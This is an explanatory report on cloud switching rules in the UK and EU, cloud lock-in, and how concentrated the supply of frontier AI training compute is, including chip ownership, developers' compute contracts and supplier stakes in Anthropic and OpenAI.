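# Cloud switching and portability mandates and concentration in frontier compute

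## What is cloud lock-in, and what has it to do with frontier AI?

Cloud lock-in occurs when a customer that rents computing from one provider would lose so much by switching that it stays even if it would rather leave. The money, time, software rewriting, retraining and risk involved are called switching costs. Fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers change provider in a year, according to the *Summary of final decision* (2025) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. The CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well, and has since pressed the two largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, to make leaving easier. The EU has set rules on switching in its Data Act.

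Both companies also rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. Training the most capable AI models, known as frontier training, takes so much computing power that few suppliers can provide enough, and some governments want to use this concentration to monitor AI. Rules written for ordinary business customers could therefore also change the market for frontier computing power, which matters for different reasons.

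### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider owns data centres full of servers and sells access to them over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines cloud computing as a service in which customers order capacity without having to speak to anyone, draw it from a pool shared with other customers, can take more or less at short notice, and have their use metered. It also classifies cloud services by how much of the work stays with the customer.

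With an infrastructure service (IaaS), the customer rents servers, storage and networks and installs everything else, including the operating system. Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual servers, is an example. With a platform service (PaaS), such as Google App Engine, the provider runs the servers and operating system and supplies building blocks like databases, and the customer brings only its own application. A software service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as Gmail.

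The big general cloud providers, chiefly AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on infrastructure and platform services in 2024, and the CMA found that this spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Switching rules mostly focus on these two layers, which lock customers in to different degrees. Infrastructure is easier to switch because one rented server is much like another. A platform service uses its provider's own commands and data formats, so an application that relies on it will not run elsewhere without changes.

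### One company that might leave

Jigsaw's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024) gives the fullest account of what stops customers from switching cloud provider. Jigsaw, a research firm, held 60 interviews at 50 companies for the CMA. The sample is too small to give percentages, and most of those interviewed had never switched, but the report describes specific cases. One is a leisure business whose customers sign up, manage their memberships and book through an app and a website that run on Azure. A senior engineer there had recently looked at the other large providers and decided to stay. He said moving was "probably a good seven figure project".

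A customer that switches clouds has to move its data out, and providers have traditionally charged an egress fee for each gigabyte moved. For its *Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios*, the CMA multiplied the amount of data each customer stored by the list price and compared the result with the customer's yearly spending. At an illustrative 7 cents a gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes would cost $7,000. That is less than 0.5% of yearly spending for a customer that spends $1.6 million, the lowest figure Jigsaw gives for its high-spending group. In the CMA's *Customer views on egress fees*, one company said these fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, and another doubted they would be among its top ten concerns. But a customer with petabytes (thousands of terabytes) to move called them a significant obstacle.

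How much weight such answers deserve is debatable. In the opinion article *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026), fellows of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cite a report for the European Commission that put one-off transfer costs below 1% of yearly cloud spending. They conclude that waiving the fees does practically nothing. The CMA nonetheless counted egress fees as a key commercial barrier. It pointed out that a company already deterred by the rewriting may never work out what the data transfer would cost, so its failure to mention fees proves little. Better evidence should be available soon, because AWS and Microsoft have now dropped the charge for UK customers who leave.

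Rewriting the code is the larger job. Software uses a cloud service through an interface, a fixed set of commands, and each provider has its own. The leisure firm uses Azure's storage, its databases and two of its services for running applications, so its engineers would have to find a substitute for each and change the code that calls it. A mobile gaming company told Jigsaw that no other provider had a database with the same properties as Amazon's DynamoDB, so moving would mean changing both the data and the code. Even code that looks portable may not work on another cloud. The leisure firm's programs use .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, and a healthcare company that moved .NET code from Azure to IBM's cloud found that components that worked on one failed on the other.

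Logins are a particular nuisance because every provider has its own system for deciding which people and programs can access what, and a migrating customer must rebuild those permissions. This was still a source of complaint in late 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists easier management of logins and access across clouds among the CMA's outstanding demands. In November the regulator asked developers for evidence on the issue (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

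Staff skills and time also make switching harder. The leisure firm's team has years of experience with Azure, and much of that knowledge would be of little use on AWS. Some managers in Jigsaw's interviews saw such skills as stranded assets. An online retailer expected a month's work but needed about three months, partly because the new provider had a different name for everything. During the move, a company usually runs and pays for both systems, and its engineers are not working on anything else. A media company took about four months to move from AWS to Google and lost two months of staff effort, although Google paid towards a consultancy to help. Its technology chief still thought the move worthwhile.

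This part of the cost may be falling. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) says AI coding agents are expected to reduce the engineering effort of switching, at least to some degree.

Contracts can also tie a customer to its provider. Under a committed-spend contract, the customer promises to buy a set amount over several years, usually for a discount. The leisure firm has a narrower commitment: it has reserved certain capacity for a couple of years at a lower rate, and would keep paying for it after leaving. It also gets a discount on Microsoft's list prices through an agreement that covers both software and cloud. Hogg and Bulla add another tie, discounts that grow as a customer buys more third-party software through its provider's online marketplace. The CMA, however, concluded that rivals could profitably compete against committed-spend contracts and that these contracts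 did not harm competition in their current form.

Discounts can also encourage switching. Providers offer free credits to win customers, and one start-up that Jigsaw interviewed deliberately used up Microsoft's credits, then moved to AWS for its credits, and finally to Google.

The last obstacle is licences. The leisure firm relies on Microsoft's database, office software and login system, and would want to keep at least some of these on the new cloud. The CMA found that customers mostly cannot take existing licences for certain Microsoft products to AWS or Google. It also found that Microsoft charged those two rivals more for some products than it charged some of its own cloud customers. By March 2026 the CMA had seen material progress on egress fees but not on licensing.

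Given all this, the engineer's decision looks sensible, but a less gloomy reading of it is also plausible. Many of the people Jigsaw spoke to thought the main providers were "80% the same", and most saw no strong reason to move. A switching rate below 1% is what one would expect whether customers were trapped or content. Jigsaw's interviews suggest a mixture, in which the barriers are high, the expected gain is small, and few managers spend much time comparing providers.

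### Portability, interoperability and multi-cloud

Portability is the ability to take data, software or an identifier such as a phone number to another supplier. The leisure firm would have it if its membership records and booking code worked on AWS as they had on Azure. Interoperability is the ability of services from different suppliers to work together. If the firm kept its app on Azure and used Google's analytics on the same records, it would need interoperability but little portability.

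Multi-cloud means using two or more cloud providers at once. A multi-cloud customer may need neither of the other two. A transport company in Jigsaw's sample keeps its ticketing on AWS and its old back-office systems on Azure. The two systems never exchange anything, and the company has no thought of moving. Companies whose services do work across clouds pay for it every month. One customer estimated that its egress fees for running that way were ten times what a single departure would cost. Signals also take time to travel between providers' buildings, a delay that regulators cannot remove. The CMA found that large customers are more likely than small ones to use several providers, but that even they generally spend most of their money with one.

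Lock-in is weaker for raw computing power. A forecasting start-up that develops its own AI models told Jigsaw that it rented AI chips from Google, AWS, Microsoft, Digital Ocean and Lambda Labs, and that an automated system chose among them by price and availability. A customer of that size can already switch between suppliers.

### Switching and concentration

Concentration is how far a market is in few hands. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

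HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², where s₁ is the first supplier's share in per cent and n is the number of suppliers. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred suppliers with 1% each score 100. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the index rises when a big firm grows at a small one's expense. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

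In a hypothetical market with four suppliers whose shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 3,400. If customers who make up a tenth of the market switch from the two large firms to the two small ones, split evenly, the shares become 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% and the HHI falls to 2,900. If they switch in the other direction, it rises to 4,100. If the two large firms swap equal shares of customers, it stays at 3,400, however many customers move.

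A rule that makes switching easier may not change the number of suppliers. The CMA treated the two issues separately. It attributed the market power of Microsoft and AWS, each with 30–40% of infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area, to concentration and to the cost of entry, because a newcomer must sink large sums into data centres before it can sell anything. It found that barriers to switching made this worse and were also a separate harm. Easier switching could draw in new suppliers by giving them customers to win, but they would still have to fund their own data centres.

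### What frontier training needs

A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using an enormous body of text and other data. A single chip would take far too long, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands or more specialised AI chips. At each step, the chips must combine their results before any of them can continue, so slow links between them leave expensive chips idle. Training clusters therefore need special networking, and developers have usually kept each cluster in a single building or on one campus.

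It also needs a great deal of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip announced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the surrounding servers, the network and the cooling. The data can be fairly compact. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or some tens of terabytes of text, though images and video take up far more room.

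Developers can build such clusters themselves, rent them from a hyperscaler, or rent them from a specialist AI cloud, a newer kind of provider, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips. Hogg and Bulla describe these specialist providers as key contributors to the computing that frontier laboratories need. The CMA concluded in 2025 that services built on AI chips had little effect on competition in the rest of cloud infrastructure, because customers could not substitute one for the other and the buyers of AI-chip services were few, mainly AI developers. If that is right, a remedy for the leisure firm's troubles does not automatically extend to the market for training clusters.

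Governments are interested in that market because computing power is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset without leaving a trace, but chips are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers, and a large cluster needs a building, a power connection and an owner. Computation can also be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute-based oversight means rules that use the amount, location or ownership of computing power to find, monitor or restrict AI training. Some of these rules set a training-compute threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties apply. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP. Other rules, known as know-your-customer duties, would require cloud providers to check who is renting their chips and sometimes report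 it.

We therefore need to know whether rules that make switching easier lower concentration among the suppliers of frontier compute, and whether lower concentration would help or hurt oversight. A government that relies on cloud providers to identify their customers has fewer companies to deal with when the market is concentrated, but it also depends more heavily on each of them.

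## Who supplies frontier compute, and how concentrated is it?

Whether a developer rents or builds its training cluster, it depends on a chain of markets that runs from cloud services through chip ownership and chip design to chip and memory manufacturing. Worldwide, cloud services and chip ownership are only moderately concentrated, but a handful of firms design and make nearly all the chips.

In the US, a market is "moderately" concentrated if its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above that. Under the 2023 guidelines, US competition authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The European Commission's 2004 merger guidelines use thresholds of 1,000 and 2,000. The authorities wrote these thresholds to decide which mergers deserve a closer look, so a high HHI is only a warning sign.

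### General cloud services

The most widely quoted global shares come from a firm of market analysts. In Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, AWS had 28% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the fourth quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. These three shares alone contribute 1,421 points to the index:

28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421

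*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports newer data from the same analysts. By the third quarter of 2026, AWS had fallen to 26% and Microsoft to 19%, while Google had risen to 16%. The three now contribute 1,293 points. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX has 3%, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2% each, and a dozen others have around 1% each. Together these smaller firms add only about 65 points, bringing the market total to about 1,360.

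The UK looks more concentrated. The CMA puts AWS and Microsoft at 30–40% each, so the two contribute between 1,800 (30² + 30²) and 3,200 (40² + 40²) points before counting Google. Part of the gap arises because the analysts' total covers the whole world, including China, where the American providers sell little, and includes platform companies such as Salesforce and Snowflake. The CMA looked at infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area.

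### Who owns the AI chips

Cloud revenue includes spending on ordinary software such as booking apps, so it is a poor guide to who supplies compute for frontier training. Ownership of AI chips is a better guide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To add up different kinds of chip, Epoch converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, so a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second counts as two. The conversion uses peak speeds, so it only roughly reflects performance on real work.

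Google leads with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Cloud revenue gives a very different ranking:

| Company | Share of global cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Approximate share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 |
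|---|---|---|
| Google | 16% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 17% |
| Amazon | 26% | 12% |
| Meta | not listed | 11% |
| Oracle | 4% | 5% |

The squares of the five ownership shares sum to about 1,200. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the rest can add at most about 150 points, so the index for chip ownership is between 1,200 and 1,400. That is close to the figure for cloud revenue, but the companies rank differently. Amazon's share of cloud revenue is twice its share of AI chips, and Meta, one of the largest chip owners, is not in the cloud ranking because it keeps its chips for its own use.

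Ownership of AI chips is loosely defined. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assign each chip to the company that controls it, even if outside investors own part of the data centre. Microsoft also rents chips from specialist AI clouds to rent out again, so a developer can be renting a cluster through two suppliers.

Chips scattered across many sites are little help for frontier training, so the size of single sites matters too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, or about half a per cent each on average. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since mid-2024 the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, so a newcomer that plans a site to match today's largest will be well behind by the time the site opens.

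### Chip design and manufacture

Nvidia supplies most of the AI computing power that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own. Google relies mainly on chips it designs itself, called TPUs (tensor processing units), which provide nearly 4 million of the company's 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world's total. AMD sells chips to the same customers as Nvidia, but its quarterly revenue from AI chips reached only about 4% of Nvidia's in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

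Even cautious assumptions give a high concentration index. If Nvidia chips provided half of the world's AI computing power and Google's provided 20%, the two companies would contribute 50² + 20² = 2,900 points. If Nvidia's share were 70%, the total would be 5,300. Nvidia's sales are also concentrated, with its four or five largest customers bringing in about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026).

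Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix of South Korea supplies 62% of it. Both shares come from Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, an anonymous explainer with figures from 2024 and 2025, so they are weaker than the other evidence in this section. But unless they are badly wrong, both markets are highly concentrated. A 90% share alone adds 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and a 62% share adds 3,844.

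Rules on switching cloud providers do not cover chip design or manufacturing. A developer that moved its training from Azure to Oracle would most likely still be using Nvidia chips made in the same TSMC factories.

### Which developers use which suppliers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column below adds where each developer gets its computing power, as of late 2026.

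| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Sources of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and TensorWave; leases a campus from SB Energy |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own data centres; Google also rents from SpaceX |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave; is setting up leased data centres |
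| Meta | 1.00 million | Meta's own data centres; rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | Its own Colossus data centres |

The order at the top is uncertain because the range for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. The totals also include research and inference (running finished models for users), so the table overstates the computing power used for training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and training. Even with all these uses included, the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

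OpenAI owns very little of its hardware. Its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and it has signed contracts for far more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a market tracker's tally of deals at face value, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, for a data-centre programme called Stargate, and $250 billion is with Azure, which OpenAI committed to when it restructured in October 2025. The tracker also puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined contracts with Amazon at $248 billion. If Anthropic's part is the $110 billion minimum in its own filing, OpenAI's is about $138 billion.

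OpenAI has also signed deals with suppliers other than the big clouds. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). That is more than five times the capacity OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025, and a campus that size will take years to build. In November it agreed to take 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from TensorWave, a specialist AI cloud, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

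Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its commitments before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The other two rows below are from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

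| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 |
| Partners that will run data centres for Anthropic | $125.2 billion in rent | five-year lease |

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments came to $895.4 billion by 2 November. That total excludes more TPU capacity that Google is due to supply between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. These figures change quickly. A week earlier, Forlini had reported a total of $542–567 billion, including the later TPUs, from the first public version of the filing.

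At the end of 2025, much of Anthropic's computing power was on an Amazon campus in Indiana, which held Amazon-designed Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. In May 2026 Anthropic also rented all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, a direct competitor. It pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). To use this mix of hardware, Anthropic spent years writing software that decides which jobs run on Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips, something few ordinary cloud customers could do.

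Google and Meta mostly train on their own machines. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include three of its main rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google is also a customer of another main rival, SpaceX. In mid-2025, Meta used roughly half of its AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. It has turned to outside suppliers for more capacity, and AIStockWire puts Meta's signed contracts at $65.2 billion.

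In 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, along with its Colossus data centres. In May SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and renting other capacity to Anthropic. Before the acquisition, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing power it used.

Chinese developers have far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta alone, and that their share has been shrinking. It does not break this total down by company. Alibaba, one of the leading developers, owns the largest Chinese cloud business in the global revenue ranking. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, after Nvidia paused official exports in response to tighter US controls. Huawei's data centre at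 Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that smugglers bring in. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a wide margin of error.

### Two buyers and many sellers

The tracker's $1.57 trillion of contracts allows a rough concentration index for the market where frontier developers buy compute. Oracle and Microsoft each have about 19% of the total and Amazon has 16%, so the three contribute about 980 points. Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave and others share the remaining 46%. Even if only three firms split that remainder equally, the index would stay below 1,700. The frontier compute market is therefore at most moderately concentrated, and less concentrated than the cloud market that the CMA examined. Oracle's share of these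 contracts is far larger than its 4% share of cloud revenue.

Among buyers, OpenAI accounts for 47% of the contract value and Anthropic for 43%, which gives a concentration index of about 4,000. The leisure firm in Jigsaw's interviews was a tiny customer of a huge supplier, but OpenAI and Anthropic are so large that a single contract with either can make a supplier rich, as Oracle's does.

These calculations are crude. Some contract values are upper limits that the buyers may never reach, a ten-year deal counts for more than a two-year deal with the same yearly payment, and the clusters that Google, Meta and SpaceX use themselves are left out. Even with a moderate index, developers may not be able to choose freely among suppliers. Supply was tight in 2026, and by May the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. Contracts also limit switching between suppliers.

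### Suppliers that own part of their customers

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares, but it may convert them only while its stake is no higher than 12%. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a separate private purchase, so Anthropic's shareholders now include cloud providers, chip designers and chip manufacturers.

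Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, a class that belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share. The commercial ties are still close. Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue between January and September 2026 from customers who bought Claude through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. Microsoft has a similar position in OpenAI, with a stake of roughly 27% at the time of the October 2025 restructuring.

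The HHI does not account for such ties. Amazon loses a sale when Anthropic rents from Google, but as a shareholder it still profits if Anthropic does well with Google's chips. The two clouds therefore have less to lose to each other than one would expect from their separate market shares. Owning stakes in customers also creates a conflict of interest for any cloud provider that has to report on them.

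### Changes since 2023

The three largest providers' combined share of the general cloud market has changed very little. It was 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their shares for the third quarter of 2026 add up to 61% again, although quarterly spending had grown from $68 billion to $168 billion. The shares have become more even, which lowers the index. The three providers contributed 1,410 points in the third quarter of 2025 and 1,293 a year later.

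Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the share of the five largest American owners rose from 63% to 71%.

The supply of rented compute to frontier developers has become less concentrated. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and by late 2026 OpenAI had at least six suppliers. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, and SpaceX became a large supplier only in 2026. The most likely cause is the chip shortage. Developers took capacity wherever they could find it, and mostly added suppliers while keeping the old ones. OpenAI, for example, promised Azure $250 billion in the same period in which it signed with Azure's rivals. Concentration fell because new suppliers entered a fast-growing market, and switching contributed little.

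Compute could become more concentrated among both AI developers and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two such companies started with a combined 20% and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Among suppliers, the analyst John Dinsdale told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit, and he expects consolidation.

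## What do the EU and UK rules require?

The EU regulates cloud switching by law, while the UK relies mostly on promises from Amazon and Microsoft. The EU's Data Act gives customers a right to leave any cloud provider. Its Digital Markets Act puts further duties on a few very large companies, which since 8 December 2026 have included Amazon for AWS and Microsoft for Azure. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided not to impose binding rules on AWS and Azure for now.

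### Leaving a provider under the Data Act

The switching rules in the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover infrastructure, platform and software services, and bind any provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Specialist AI clouds and companies that resell capacity rented from another provider have the same basic duties as hyperscalers. Resellers can also use the rules to leave their own suppliers.

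Suppose that Jigsaw's leisure firm, which has a booking app on Azure, were in the EU and wanted to move to AWS. Before the firm signed up, Microsoft would have had to put the switching terms in a written contract, disclose any early-termination penalty, and warn of services that are very complex or costly to leave. Microsoft must also keep an online register of the formats in which customers can export their data.

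To leave, the firm gives notice, which the contract can set at no more than two months. It can name a new provider, move to its own servers, or ask Microsoft to erase its data. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which Microsoft must keep the service running and secure, give reasonable help and point out known risks of interruption. The contract ends when the move succeeds. The firm then has at least 30 more days to retrieve any data it left behind, after which Microsoft must delete the firm's data.

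Thirty days is short for a migration. The online retailer in Jigsaw's interviews needed about three months and the media company about four. If a provider considers 30 days technically unfeasible, it must notify the customer within 14 working days, justify the delay, and propose a transition of no more than seven months. The provider bears the burden of proof. The customer may extend the transition once, without permission, for as long as it thinks appropriate. With full notice, a departure takes about three months, or up to nine if the provider proves its case, and longer only if the customer extends it.

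Article 27 requires everyone involved in a switch, including the new provider, to cooperate in good faith. The old provider must hand over the data in a machine-readable format, but the customer and the new provider are responsible for loading it into the new system.

### What moves and what the customer must rebuild

The firm can take its "exportable data", which is the data it put into the service or generated by using it. It can also take its "digital assets", such as its own applications, security settings and virtual machines, if it has a right to use them independent of the Azure contract. Microsoft may hold back its trade secrets and anything whose export would create a security hole, but it may not use these exceptions to impede or delay the move.

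How much the old provider must do to help a customer's systems work at the new provider depends on the kind of service. For infrastructure, it must take all reasonable measures in its power to help the customer reach "functional equivalence". Recital 86, one of the explanatory notes that precede the law's articles, defines this as a minimum level of functionality at which the new service delivers a materially comparable outcome from the same input. The duty covers only features that both providers offer. A booking program that ran on a rented Azure server should therefore run comparably on a rented AWS server. Microsoft has to supply documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but it does not have to rebuild anything inside AWS.

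For platform and software services, the provider must instead give its customers, and the providers they are moving to, free access to open interfaces, with enough documentation for a programmer to write software that communicates with the service. The European Commission can publish common standards for specific types of service, and providers then have 12 months to comply. If no standard exists, the customer is entitled to an export of its data in a structured, commonly used format.

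This puts the stronger duty on the layer that customers can already leave more easily. Much of what the leisure firm's engineers would have to rewrite depends on Azure's databases and application services. For those services, the Data Act entitles the firm to an export file and a good description of the interface, but its engineers must still do the rewriting. The mobile gaming company that relied on Amazon's DynamoDB would be no better off, because exporting its data would not give it a database with the same properties at another provider. Article 30 also exempts providers from developing new technologies or disclosing trade secrets.

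Common standards could narrow this gap, but the market was slow to adopt those from an earlier EU initiative, which ended in 2016, as recital 100 of the law acknowledges. In March 2026 the CMA still described the new standards as something the EU was expected to produce. AWS has meanwhile published the required register, with data formats for more than 200 services, and "portability cards" for its main ones.

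### Charges that end and charges that remain

Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider. From that date it may not charge for switching at all, including for egress or any support the law requires it to give. The customer still pays the normal price of the service until the contract ends, and an agreed price for any extra help they order.

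Customers who use two providers in parallel get less relief from fees than those who switch. Article 34 lets a provider keep charging them for moving data between clouds, as long as the fee does not exceed its costs. The drafters reasoned that switching moves the data once, while parallel use moves it continually. At-cost fees may matter more than free switching to the Jigsaw customer whose fees for running across clouds were ten times what a single departure would cost.

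Early-termination penalties could matter far more than either. Recital 89 permits fixed-term contracts with "proportionate" penalties for leaving early, but the law does not define the word. A hypothetical customer might commit to spending $1.6 million a year for three years and leave after the first. A penalty of just 10% of the remaining $3.2 million would be $320,000, about 46 times the $7,000 that moving 100 terabytes would cost at an illustrative list price. A customer with a large commitment has a right to leave on two months' notice, but the value of that right depends on what penalties courts and regulators accept as proportionate.

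The ban on switching charges began to change prices three years before its deadline. The CMA's *Appendix N* reports that Google announced free data transfer for departing customers on 11 January 2024, the day the Data Act entered into force. AWS followed on 5 March and Microsoft on 13 March. All three offers applied worldwide, and Microsoft told the CMA that it had introduced its programme in response to the EU law. IBM planned to cut its fees to cost for EU customers only. Civo, a small British provider, dropped all its egress fees in April 2024, including those for customers who were staying.

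The three large programmes came with restrictions:

- Each gave customers 60 days to finish the move.
- AWS required approval in advance, and its credit covered one transfer of the stored data.
- Google covered only data in certain storage and data-management products.
- Microsoft covered only data in Azure's storage service, sent over the ordinary internet rather than its own faster network. The customer had to cancel every Azure subscription first and then apply a second time to get the money back.

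The CMA objected that a credit for a single transfer is not enough, because customers who are switching usually run both systems for a while and send some data more than once.

### Exemptions and the Digital Omnibus

Article 31 exempts providers of custom-built services from the ban on switching charges, the duty to help with functional equivalence and the duty to follow common standards. To qualify, a service must have had most of its main features built for one customer's specific needs, or all of its components developed for that customer. The provider must also not offer it at broad commercial scale in its catalogue. The customer keeps its rights to notice, transition and export. A training cluster that a provider designs for a single AI developer might qualify.

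Before the customer signs, the provider must tell them which duties do not apply. If the provider later sells the service widely, all the duties apply. None of the switching rules apply to trial versions supplied for testing for a limited time.

The EU's legislators are considering amendments to the Data Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. For contracts dated 12 September 2025 or earlier, the amendments would lift most switching duties from services that the provider has adapted to one customer's needs, and from services that small and mid-sized providers sell. Neither exemption would cover infrastructure services, and the ban on switching charges would remain. The amendments would also confirm, at least for smaller providers, that a fixed-term contract may include a proportionate early-termination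 penalty.

The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it mainly as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position, and the original Data Act applies until the two agree on a final text. Even if the Commission's version passed unchanged, it would make little difference to rented servers and chips.

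### Gatekeeper status for AWS and Azure

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Its list of services included cloud computing from the start, but no cloud provider had ever qualified as a gatekeeper. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of counting cloud users. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by passing size thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. Cloud providers mostly sell to companies under large contracts, so the individuals who use their services are hard to count.

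The Commission can also designate a company after a market investigation, and it opened one each for AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. In June 2026 it told both companies its preliminary view that they should be designated, and it confirmed that view on 8 December. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, AWS and Azure are the EU's two largest cloud providers, many businesses depend on them to reach consumers, and proprietary technical features make it hard to switch away. The Commission said their heavy investment in AI services reinforces this position. It also said they had held a leading position for nearly two decades, which fits AWS, launched in 2006, better than Azure, which opened to paying customers in 2010.

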